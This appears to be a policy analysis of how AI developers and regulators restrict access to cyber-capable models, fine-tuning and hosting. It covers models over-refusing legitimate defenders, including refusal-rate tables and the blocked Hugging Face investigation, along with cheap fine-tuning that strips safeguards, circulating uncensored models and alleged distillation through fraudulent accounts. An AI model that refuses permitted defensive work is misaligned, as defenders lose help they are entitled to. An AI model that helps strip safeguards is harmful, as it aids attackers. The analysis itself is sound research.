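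Approval covers a firm's work on its own systems. To work on clients' systems, the firm needs a separate approval, under which its staff may use the model but clients receive only finished reports. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI likewise forbids Daybreak customers to resell access or pass it on, and directs companies that want to build products to a partner programme.

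Anthropic stores data from everyone in its programme, except customers that keep an existing exemption from data retention, and its staff can review conversations that automated checks have flagged. Because of the exemption, some of the most capable users may leave the fewest records, although Anthropic can still close their accounts.

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the public guide mentions no appeal for removed customers. An organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 people also loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

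Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares these programmes to the checks banks run on new customers, with extra scrutiny for risky ones. The procedures are similar, but the law prescribes the banks' checks, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI write their own rules. Helton is unsure whether Anthropic is mainly worried about safety or its own liability.

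### The government's part

A company applying for Red Team Access can read the checklist and see which requirements it doesn't meet. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. It tells these applicants what they must show, but not how US officials weigh it or whether those officials can veto an applicant. A Danish grid operator that wants Specialized Access therefore depends partly on US officials whose criteria it cannot read.

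The government took a more direct part in June 2026, when Lutnick decided in his second letter which "trusted partners" could return to Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to customers known to the government. OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 Sol for general use with its standard safeguards, and applies the approval process to versions with fewer safeguards. But the government has kept some influence over Mythos. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has been widening access alongside US government partners.

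### Who got in

Anthropic named 11 partners in April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of these work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

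OpenAI admitted far more customers. According to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September. The organisations included security companies, defence organisations and police forces. There may be fewer than 2,000 organisations, since one can have several workspaces. The figure also combines Blue and Red, so it does not show how many customers have the specialised models.

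Even 2,000 is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic had admitted roughly 200 partners by June. The partners were well chosen if one repair at Microsoft protects millions of customers, but a regional hospital also runs old software that no partner maintains.

Both developers have tried to reach the rest through other companies' products. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced that business customers could have its Claude Security tool scan their code with Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar plan to put its cyber models into partners' products and services, of which there were more than 35 by September. Customers get the findings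 but can't steer the model, which is a sensible way to share the benefit without the danger. It also favors the security companies that developers choose as partners, because smaller rivals have to compete without the model or go through approval themselves.

### How long the head start lasts

The head start helps with a given flaw only if the software's owner releases a fix and users install it before attackers get a model that can find the same flaw.

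Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, a comparable one would arrive sooner, between August and November, counting from April. Kimi K3, released in July, was not comparable, so defenders had at least three months and probably more.

The head start lasts until a comparable model is available with weak safeguards or none. A rival model does not end it if its developer also restricts access. For example, when OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November, it gave the model only to some Daybreak Red customers at first.

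### Repairs by companies

The best evidence of repairs comes from companies that fixed their own products. In a 22 May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches.

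The roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, but Anthropic did not say how many they had repaired. It wanted to protect users while repairs were under way, which is a good reason to withhold details of individual flaws but a weaker one for withholding the number repaired.

Companies also fixed many flaws without the restricted model. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source software depends mostly on volunteers. If that is right, the number of people available to fix flaws may matter more than which model finds them.

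Firefox also shows that a head start can expire. Mozilla had done about as well as anyone in the spring, but in November OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as serious, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. Some may have been in new code, but either way defenders need a new head start with each stronger model.

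### Repairs to open-source software

Progress has been much slower in open-source software, for which Anthropic publishes running totals. The security site Openwall (2026) recorded the count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November. The last two rows of the table are derived from the other rows.

| Flaws found by Claude models in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
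|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these five months, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23, so the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled.

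Many of the November reports were recent, so some delay is normal. The security industry usually gives a software owner 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. But every report in the May column was more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws in those early reports, 967 of the 1,596 (about 60%) would still have had no known patch. The true share is probably higher, because some of the patches must have fixed flaws that Anthropic reported later.

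This looks worse than it is for several reasons. By Anthropic's account, 1,129 of the reports it had made by May were unvetted, so some may be false alarms. A maintainer may decide that a real flaw is too minor to fix. Anthropic also misses some patches released without an announcement. However, a patch protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic warns that its count does not measure whether they have.

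Maintainers seem to have prioritized serious flaws. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them, or 14%, compared with about 2% of the less severe ones. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average probably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slow ones.

Some maintainers, already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs. Approving more customers will not help much, since it produces more findings for the same few people. Anthropic's initial funding had a similar imbalance, with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It later announced another $35 million in credits, partly for patching. Credits can pay for a model to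 draft a repair, but a maintainer still needs time to check it.

Independent checks are scarce. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, searched public records early in the project and found 40 flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly to Glasswing. The search was too early to be conclusive, since owners usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it. VulnCheck complained in a later post that Anthropic's ledger of findings lacked links to the public records and the measures used to calculate severity. By November, Anthropic was publishing severity ratings in the ledger, along with public record numbers for flaws whose waiting period had ended. Outsiders can therefore check a growing share of Anthropic's findings, but not yet most of them.

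OpenAI's results are harder to judge. It reported that GPT-6 Cyber had created working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, and that 588 were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying CyberScoop, states that the software's owners had patched everything. But UA.News, relaying Channel NewsAsia, reports that Mozilla had begun issuing fixes for Firefox and that OpenAI had given Linux developers data on 304 critical findings, with proposed repairs. The second account is more specific and more plausible, because repairing hundreds of Linux flaws before the announcement would have been unusually fast.

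The head start has therefore probably worked for large companies that repair their own products, but only partly for the open-source code they rely on. The unrepaired findings also create a new risk, because nobody had a list of several thousand working leads before April, and such a list would be very valuable to a thief.

### Customers in China and the copying of answers

Approval programmes add to broader bans. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI serves customers in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by owners from China or another country it does not serve. As a result, a Chinese retailer's subsidiary in Singapore lost access to Claude even for answering customers' emails. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic can also ban accounts that connect from unsupported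 places or fail its identity check.

If Anthropic is right, three Chinese developers evaded these bans on a large scale. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the developers had bought access from resellers, and one reseller network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once.

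Those totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks. This may help explain why the campaigns grew so large before Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic could count the exchanges only because they passed through its own servers. Its monitoring still came too late, because closing an account does not recover the answers already collected through it.

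These figures are allegations by Anthropic, which competes with the three developers and wants tighter restrictions on them. Outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts, because Anthropic holds the records. The American agencies made a similar accusation against six developers in their September warning. That carries some weight, but the agencies may have relied partly on what Anthropic and its rivals told them. OpenAI claimed in November that attempts to misuse its models had increased, including attempts by groups trying to distil them, but the UA.News coverage gives no numbers.

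The accounts Anthropic described were ordinary ones, so the episode does not show that approved customers leaked anything. Ordinary accounts are less useful for copying hacking skills because the model refuses most requests for exploits, which it would answer for an approved customer. If someone trying to copy those skills obtained an approved account, even a modest number of exchanges could be more useful than millions of answers about everyday programming.

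Both programmes take sensible precautions against this. OpenAI makes individual Daybreak users sign in with a physical security key, which a thief cannot copy like a password. Anthropic limits the number of people in the higher tiers. From 15 December 2026, it will also stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access. If such a key leaks, it keeps working until someone replaces it.

But leakage becomes more likely with every organisation a developer admits. Suppose each approved organisation has a one in a thousand chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then

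1 − 0.999ⁿ

for n organisations. That is 5% for the 50 organisations in the first Glasswing group, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. The figure of one in a thousand is invented, and one leak need not be a disaster if the developer notices quickly and closes the account. Still, a developer that wants to reach hundreds of thousands of defenders has to assume that some attackers will get in with them, and it will need to rely more on monitoring than on vetting.

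### Defenders who are refused

Developers' safeguards also block people who have good reasons for their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many cyber defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work.

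OpenAI also published a test of how often its models carry out advanced requests, such as writing a chain of exploits or getting around a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary customer | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For these requests, approval for Daybreak Blue made almost no difference. Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refuses what OpenAI trained it to refuse. The test consists of requests that would be very useful to an attacker, such as one for a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts a browser's cookies, so the result is less alarming than it looks. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and the test does not measure how often Blue customers get help with ordinary defensive work.

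Independent researchers who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable are the most likely to lose out. They can apply for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access, but not for Daybreak Red or Red Team Access, however good their record. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers complained that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. Their complaint is reasonable, although those attackers are also using weaker models, at least until open-weight models catch up.

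Approval can be quick. Claude blocked a researcher writing for AppSec Santa in the morning, and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon. The request was just as dangerous by then, and Anthropic had learned only who was making it. For work that both attackers and defenders do, the identity of the person asking is often the only useful difference.

### Hugging Face's open-weight model

In July 2026, hosted models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

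The block itself looks like a fault in the safeguards. An investigator has to show the model what the intruder did, and a filter that reacts to malicious code will probably react the same way whether the person wants to understand the attack or repeat it. A better filter would distinguish investigators from attackers more often, but not every time, since attackers can also claim to be investigating a break-in.

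Approval is meant to handle the cases that filters get wrong, but it did not help when Hugging Face needed it. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. That is quick for an approval process, but a company with an intruder in its systems needs access sooner. Developers could help more by approving likely victims before an attack, or by running an emergency desk that could lift the filters within an hour and review the logs later.

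So both were at fault, and both developers have since made changes that could prevent a repeat, though only for companies that have applied. OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August to cover incident response with its filters off, and Anthropic introduced Defense Access in October to cover incident response and malware analysis.

Hugging Face's use of the Chinese model counts as displacement to an unmonitored channel, but it probably did no harm and some good. It also kept the evidence of the break-in on Hugging Face's own machines. Few victims could do the same, because most hospitals and town councils lack both the hardware and the staff to run a large model themselves. If a hosted model refuses to help them during an attack, they will more likely go without a model's help.

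## Restricting who may fine-tune

If a hosted model refuses a request, the user can also fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing. Most fine-tuning is ordinary, like the software firm's work on insurance letters. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, attributes 21% of downloads to models fine-tuned on examples and another 16% to models given further general training. Any restriction on fine-tuning therefore has to separate a few harmful changes from many useful ones.

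### What the original developer can control

To fine-tune a closed model, a customer usually uploads a file of example questions and answers, and the developer runs the training on its own servers. The developer can turn the customer away, inspect the file, test the new version before anyone uses it, and monitor how people use it.

Inspecting the file is probably the least reliable of these checks. A developer can easily reject a file of openly malicious examples, but harmless examples can also weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning could compromise safety even when the customer did not intend it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines the same fragility under benign fine-tuning, so researchers still treat it as an open problem. To know whether a fine-tuned model still refuses dangerous requests, a developer has to test the model itself, which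 is one of the safeguards Gomes recommends.

If the tests miss something, the developer of a closed model still has its logs and filters. Fine-tuning can remove refusals from the weights, but a filter that runs as a separate program will still check each answer.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can restrict who fine-tunes it only through a licence. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that licences with acceptable-use policies, which forbid certain purposes, are gradually replacing fully permissive ones by share of downloads. Such a licence has some effect on a company with lawyers but much less on an anonymous uploader, because the developer would have to discover the breach, identify the uploader and sue.

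European law also limits what such a licence can contain. The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer loses this exemption if its licence allows only research, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. The licence may forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate. The developer may also verify who downloads the model, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates by country of origin.

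It is less clear whether a developer can forbid people from removing the safeguards and still keep the exemption. The guidelines require that anyone may alter the model freely, and they mention safety terms only for how people use it. Banning cyberattacks in the licence is therefore probably less likely to lose a developer the exemption than banning the fine-tuning that makes the model help with them.

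### The European threshold

The Commission considers that a fine-tuner takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

If a fine-tuner doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for original models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for those without.

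The threshold is very high for ordinary work. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so for a model of a given size, a third of the computing power means about a third of the original data. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a fine-tuner would reach the threshold after about 5 trillion. If the software firm trains the model five times over on an archive of 100 million tokens of insurance letters, it uses 500 million tokens, or one ten-thousandth of that amount.

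The Commission intended this. Its *General FAQ* says that fine-tuners will become providers only in exceptional cases and that most will have no provider duties. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the test, and describe it as primarily forward-looking. A fine-tuner who meets the test has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the fine-tuner must also notify the Commission, and must assess and reduce that risk.

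Who counts as the fine-tuner is not always clear. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the Commission suggests that whoever controls the weights, often the developer, may count as having made the change. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later AI Office FAQ in which operational control over the resulting system is also a factor.

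Below the threshold, responsibility seems to stay with the original developer. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says the guidelines implicitly suggest this, except when a fine-tuner markets the altered model under its own name or trademark. This works reasonably well for a closed model. For an open-weight model, it could make the developer responsible for changes it cannot observe or reverse, which gives a cautious developer a reason not to publish the weights.

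These rules may have changed since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but does not report a different threshold for fine-tuners. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Why a compute threshold misses the removal of safeguards

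Removing a model's safeguards takes very little training. Gomes reports that Qi and colleagues did it with a handful of examples and less than a dollar. Their method worked on Meta's open-weight Llama-2 and also on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. Both models are old, but safeguards on open-weight models have not become much harder to remove. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough, and that techniques meant to make safeguards resistant to tampering remain insufficient. Judging by its title, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about more recent defences.

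Training the 15-trillion-token model in ten passes over 100 examples of 500 tokens each uses 500,000 tokens, one ten-millionth of the amount at which the threshold applies. The insurance firm did nothing dangerous but used a thousand times as many. Any computing-power threshold low enough to cover the dangerous change would also cover the firm.

The mismatch arises because the amount of training roughly indicates how much a model has learned but doesn't reliably show how much its behavior has changed. Teaching a model organic chemistry takes a great deal of data. If a model already knows the chemistry but refuses to discuss some of it, training it to answer takes much less data because only the refusals have to change.

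The Commission still had sensible reasons for choosing computing power. The main duties are to provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and these are worth demanding when someone has added a lot of data. A person who strips a model's safeguards with 100 examples would have almost nothing to document. That person may not even be a provider, because the Act applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may not include a hobbyist uploading a file for free.

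The rule could be read to cover such changes. Computing power is only an indicative test, and the underlying question includes whether the systemic risk has changed significantly. The Commission could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model changes its systemic risk, however little training it took, and then treat a company that sold the altered model as a provider. That would help against businesses that regulators can identify and locate.

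The guidelines shift duties to large-scale fine-tuners on the ground that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the resulting change in risk. However, developers can foresee that safeguards may be cheaply removed, since researchers have demonstrated this for years. A developer with systemic-risk duties should therefore assess an open-weight model before release as if its safeguards were already gone. Requiring this is more realistic than restricting the fine-tuning itself, although it helps only with models that fall under those duties.

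Gomes also suggests using liability. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, companies that deploy modified models can be liable for damage the models cause, regardless of how much training the modification took. He acknowledges that liability does little about non-commercial misuse.

### Altered models in circulation

People openly share large numbers of altered models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and looked through everything 15 prolific producers had published. GPT-5 classified 12,360 of the 17,727 candidates as connected with the removal of safeguards.

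| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

There are more than two compressed copies for every original model. The copies are easier to run at home, and deleting the original does not remove them. Merged models are also a problem for any rule based on training, since someone can make one by combining the weights of existing models without training anything.

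The same paper found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Someone who installs one of these projects may get a model without safeguards even if they weren't looking for one.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier count that used a different method, reached a similar total. It identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or less than 2%. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The similar totals don't show that growth stopped after that, because the later search relied on keywords and known producers and counted repositories. It could therefore count one altered model several times and miss another whose name didn't suggest it had been altered.

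*Consiglieres in the Shadow* also gives an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. The average doesn't represent a typical uncensored model well, because each of the ten most popular had at least 2.5 million downloads. By comparison, *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open models between November 2023 and March 2026. The periods and sets of models differ, but altered models are clearly a small part of the ecosystem, even though they amount to a large number of files.

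Hugging Face had flagged only 16.52% of the uncensored models as violating its content policy, and it labeled those models as not suitable for all audiences. The label informs visitors but doesn't prevent people who want such a model from getting it.

These counts measure the supply of altered models, not how people use them. Novelists use uncensored models to write violent scenes, and security researchers use them to study malware. The counts also don't show how many people turned to an altered model because a closed one had refused them, which would measure displacement. They do show that anyone who wants a model without safeguards can find one ready-made, so a rule that stopped all new fine-tuning would still leave thousands of altered models available. Those models will become outdated, though, so a restriction on new ones would matter more each year if it could be enforced.

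### A game between developer and fine-tuner

Most commercial fine-tuners want a product that customers will trust, and do not want to remove safeguards. How the law divides the work of making a model safe matters for them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this division as a game and finds that a weak rule imposed only on fine-tuners can make the final product less safe.

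Safety is a single number that starts at zero. A regulator first announces minimum levels, or floors, for the developer, the fine-tuner or both. The developer then brings the model to a safety level β0, at a cost of c0β0². The fine-tuner raises it to β1, at a cost of c1(β1 − β0)². The costs are quadratic, so each additional improvement is more expensive than the last. The product earns revenue of rβ1, which means that customers pay more for a safer product. The developer receives a share δ of this revenue and the fine-tuner receives the rest. Their payoffs are

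developer: δrβ1 − c0β0²

fine-tuner: (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

If either of them walks away, both get zero.

If the developer and fine-tuner split the revenue equally (δ = 0.5), r is 4 and both costs are 1, each receives 2 for every unit of final safety. Without regulation, the fine-tuner improves the model until the next bit of safety costs as much as it brings in, which happens after it adds 1 unit, wherever the developer stopped. The developer anticipates this, so it expects to earn 2(β0 + 1) − β0², which is highest at β0 = 1. Final safety is 2, and each player earns 3.

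Now the regulator requires the fine-tuner to reach at least 1.9. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.9, even though the product already exceeded the minimum, because the developer can now do nothing. If the developer leaves β0 at zero, the fine-tuner would prefer to stop at 1 but must continue to 1.9. The fine-tuner pays 3.61 to earn 3.8 and keeps 0.19, which is still better than not participating. The developer earns 3.8 at no cost, compared with 3 before.

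| Rule | β0 | Final safety β1 | Developer's payoff | Fine-tuner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor of 1.4 on the fine-tuner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor of 1.9 on the fine-tuner | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 2.1 on the fine-tuner | 0.05 | 2.1 | 4.20 | 0 |
| Floors of 1 on the developer and 1.9 on the fine-tuner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Floors of 1.1 on the developer and 2.2 on the fine-tuner | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

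The same thing happens for every floor between 1.5 and 2. A developer that does nothing gets a payoff of twice the floor, which exceeds its usual 3 once the floor is above 1.5. The fine-tuner can meet the floor alone as long as it is no higher than 2. A floor below 1.5 has no effect, and floors just above 1.5 reduce final safety the most, by about a quarter.

A floor slightly above 2 makes the product a little safer than it would be without regulation. At 2.1, the fine-tuner would lose money if the developer did nothing, so the developer contributes just enough (about 0.05) to keep it in business. The fine-tuner now does almost all the work and earns nothing from it. The developer gains money and bargaining power from the floor, even though the floor applies only to the fine-tuner.

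A floor of 1 on the developer removes the problem. The developer can no longer drop below its old level, the fine-tuner adds its usual unit, and the outcome is the same as without regulation. If the regulator goes slightly further, with floors of 1.1 and 2.2, both companies earn more than they did without regulation and the product is safer. Without regulation, each company stopped adding safety when its own half of the revenue no longer covered the cost, ignoring the half that went to the other. Both would have liked to promise more safety, but neither could trust the other to keep the promise. The law requires both to provide more, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

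Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor on the fine-tuner backfires whenever both sides get a share of the revenue. The range of floors that backfire depends on which side has more power. In the example, floors from about 1.26 to 2 would backfire if the developer kept 75% of the revenue, but only those from 1.75 to 2 would if it kept 25%. They also solved 49,686 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found backfiring under each of the three bargaining rules they tried.

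### What the game leaves out

The game has not been compared with the behaviour of real companies. Its developer can also neglect safety more freely than a real one, which sells the same model to many customers, including some the rule doesn't cover, and would lose revenue from them if it did nothing about safety. The paper includes an example with three fine-tuners, in which a floor on all of them lowered safety for two. A floor on only one small industry would probably change the developer's behaviour less.

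Treating safety as one number also hides the differences between hazards that matter most in practice. A hospital's fine-tuner can teach a model to give better advice on medicines, but that doesn't stop the model from helping with malware. If only the developer can effectively reduce a hazard, extra work by the fine-tuner can't replace the developer's, and a developer that cuts back on safety work does more damage than the game implies.

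In the game, the fine-tuner can raise safety but not lower it, so the game covers the insurance firm but not someone who trains a model to stop refusing. It also assumes that both players obey the safety floors because the penalties are strict. Neither assumption holds for people who upload uncensored models, many of whom a regulator could not easily identify.

The assumption that nobody can leave matters most for displacement. The fine-tuner accepts a payoff of 0.19 because its only alternative is zero. In reality, it might be able to switch to a developer the regulator cannot reach.

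Suppose the fine-tuner in the example can use a free open-weight model from such a developer and sell its product where no floor applies. It keeps all the revenue, but the model is weaker, so the product earns 3 per unit of safety instead of 4. The foreign developer has done no safety work. The fine-tuner would stop at a safety level of 1.5 and earn 2.25. Without regulation, it stays with its present developer, where it earns 3.

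With this alternative available, a floor of 1.9 is less attractive to the developer. If the developer did nothing, the fine-tuner would leave and the developer would earn nothing. This threat protects the fine-tuner and makes the developer raise β0 to about 0.66, which reduces the developer's payoff from 3.8 to 3.37. Final safety is still only 1.9, but the range of floors that backfire shrinks from 1.5–2 to about 1.7–2.

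The option to leave has the opposite effect when the floor is strict. Suppose the developer sells one standard model with β0 = 1 to thousands of customers and won't improve it for this one. The regulator sets a floor of 3 on the fine-tuner. If the fine-tuner stays, it pays 4 to add 2 units of safety, receives 6 and keeps 2. In the original game it would accept that, and the product would have a safety level of 3. But if it can keep 2.25 elsewhere, it leaves, and the product has a safety level of 1.5, which is lower than with no rule. If nobody monitors use of the new product, the move adds to the unmonitored fraction in the harm formula.

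So a regulator that ignores the alternative supplier will be too pessimistic about weak floors and too optimistic about strict ones. How strict a floor can be depends on how good the alternative is, and the alternative is often quite good because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones.

The EU has made it harder for fine-tuners to escape a minimum standard by switching suppliers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a foreign model counts as being on the EU market once a company builds it into a system that it sells there. If the foreign developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the company selling the system becomes the model's provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. A firm that sells to Europeans therefore gains little by choosing a supplier that ignores European law, and may end up with more duties than before. A firm that sells elsewhere, or someone working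 at home, can still switch to such a supplier.

### When developers respond by changing how open they are

Developers can also make it harder for fine-tuners to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a related game in which the developer chooses how open to make its model and a deployer may later switch to a rival. A more open model comes with more information and resources that help others adapt it. This makes adaptation cheaper, but the same knowledge can make competing models easier to use.

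How open the developer makes its model depends on how much the deployer learns by working with it. When the deployer learns little, the developer charges a high fee and makes the model fully open. As learning becomes more important, the developer at first restricts openness to keep the deployer from switching. When learning is stronger still, the deployer's experience with the model is enough to keep it from switching, so the developer can be more open again.

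A law that requires full openness can therefore also backfire. It may make switching so attractive that the developer gives up on low fees, which only pay off if the deployer stays. The higher fee can then reduce initial adaptation, even though the model is more open. Xu and colleagues add that developers find it harder to keep deployers who can take their experience to another model.

This lets the developer partly choose the value of the alternative supplier, which was fixed at 2.25 in the worked case. A developer that faces a floor on its fine-tuners could publish less about its model, so that what they learn is of little use elsewhere, and then leave more of the safety work to them. To prevent this, a regulator would have to check the developer's terms and documentation as well as the safety of the final product.

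*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) relaxes a different assumption. It models a regulator who sets a minimum level of openness and a penalty for missing it, and examines how each affects the developer's decision and the fine-tuner's investment. A limited penalty is closer to the AI Act, under which a large developer could compare the maximum fine with what it would earn by ignoring the rule. None of these games combines safety floors, imperfect compliance and a supplier outside the regulator's reach, so the worked case with an exit only roughly indicates what a full analysis would find.

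## Restricting who may host models and rent out computing power

Most users of the largest open-weight models depend on companies that run the models or rent out computing power, which makes these companies attractive targets for regulation. Nine hosts offered GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter within days of its release, and a regulator can inspect nine companies far more easily than all their customers. Hosts can also keep records and refuse service.

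A host that runs the model can see far more than a cloud company that only rents out servers. A co-location company may see even less, because it supplies only space, power and cooling for other companies' machines and may not know who is using the machines.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies identify the owner behind every account and report foreign customers' training of large models that might help with cyberattacks, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024). The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 instead restricts shipments of chips to data centres abroad and makes the suppliers find out who will rent the chips.

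### The November rule

Before November, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but it appeared that they could rent them abroad. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to earlier BIS advice that providing computing power is not an export. BIS later became stricter. In May 2025 it said that supplying chips to hosts that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains. A year later it confirmed that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries also need a licence to receive the chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

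The new rule measures computing power in units of total processing performance. A chip's figure is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

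Suppose a Norwegian cloud company orders 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and plans to rent 400 of them to a Chinese online retailer. Those 400 chips amount to 14.4 million units, so the supplier needs a licence. To learn of such plans, the supplier must ask for the cloud company's checks on its own customers, which must cover who owns or controls each one. If the cloud company cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the plan. If the cloud company takes on the retailer only a year after delivery, the cloud company itself needs BIS's authorisation, because the change of use counts as a new transfer. The retailer could not avoid the rule by using an intermediary either. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company.

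The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and will decide them case by case, but has not said which factors it will consider. This gives officials considerable discretion over foreign cloud companies.

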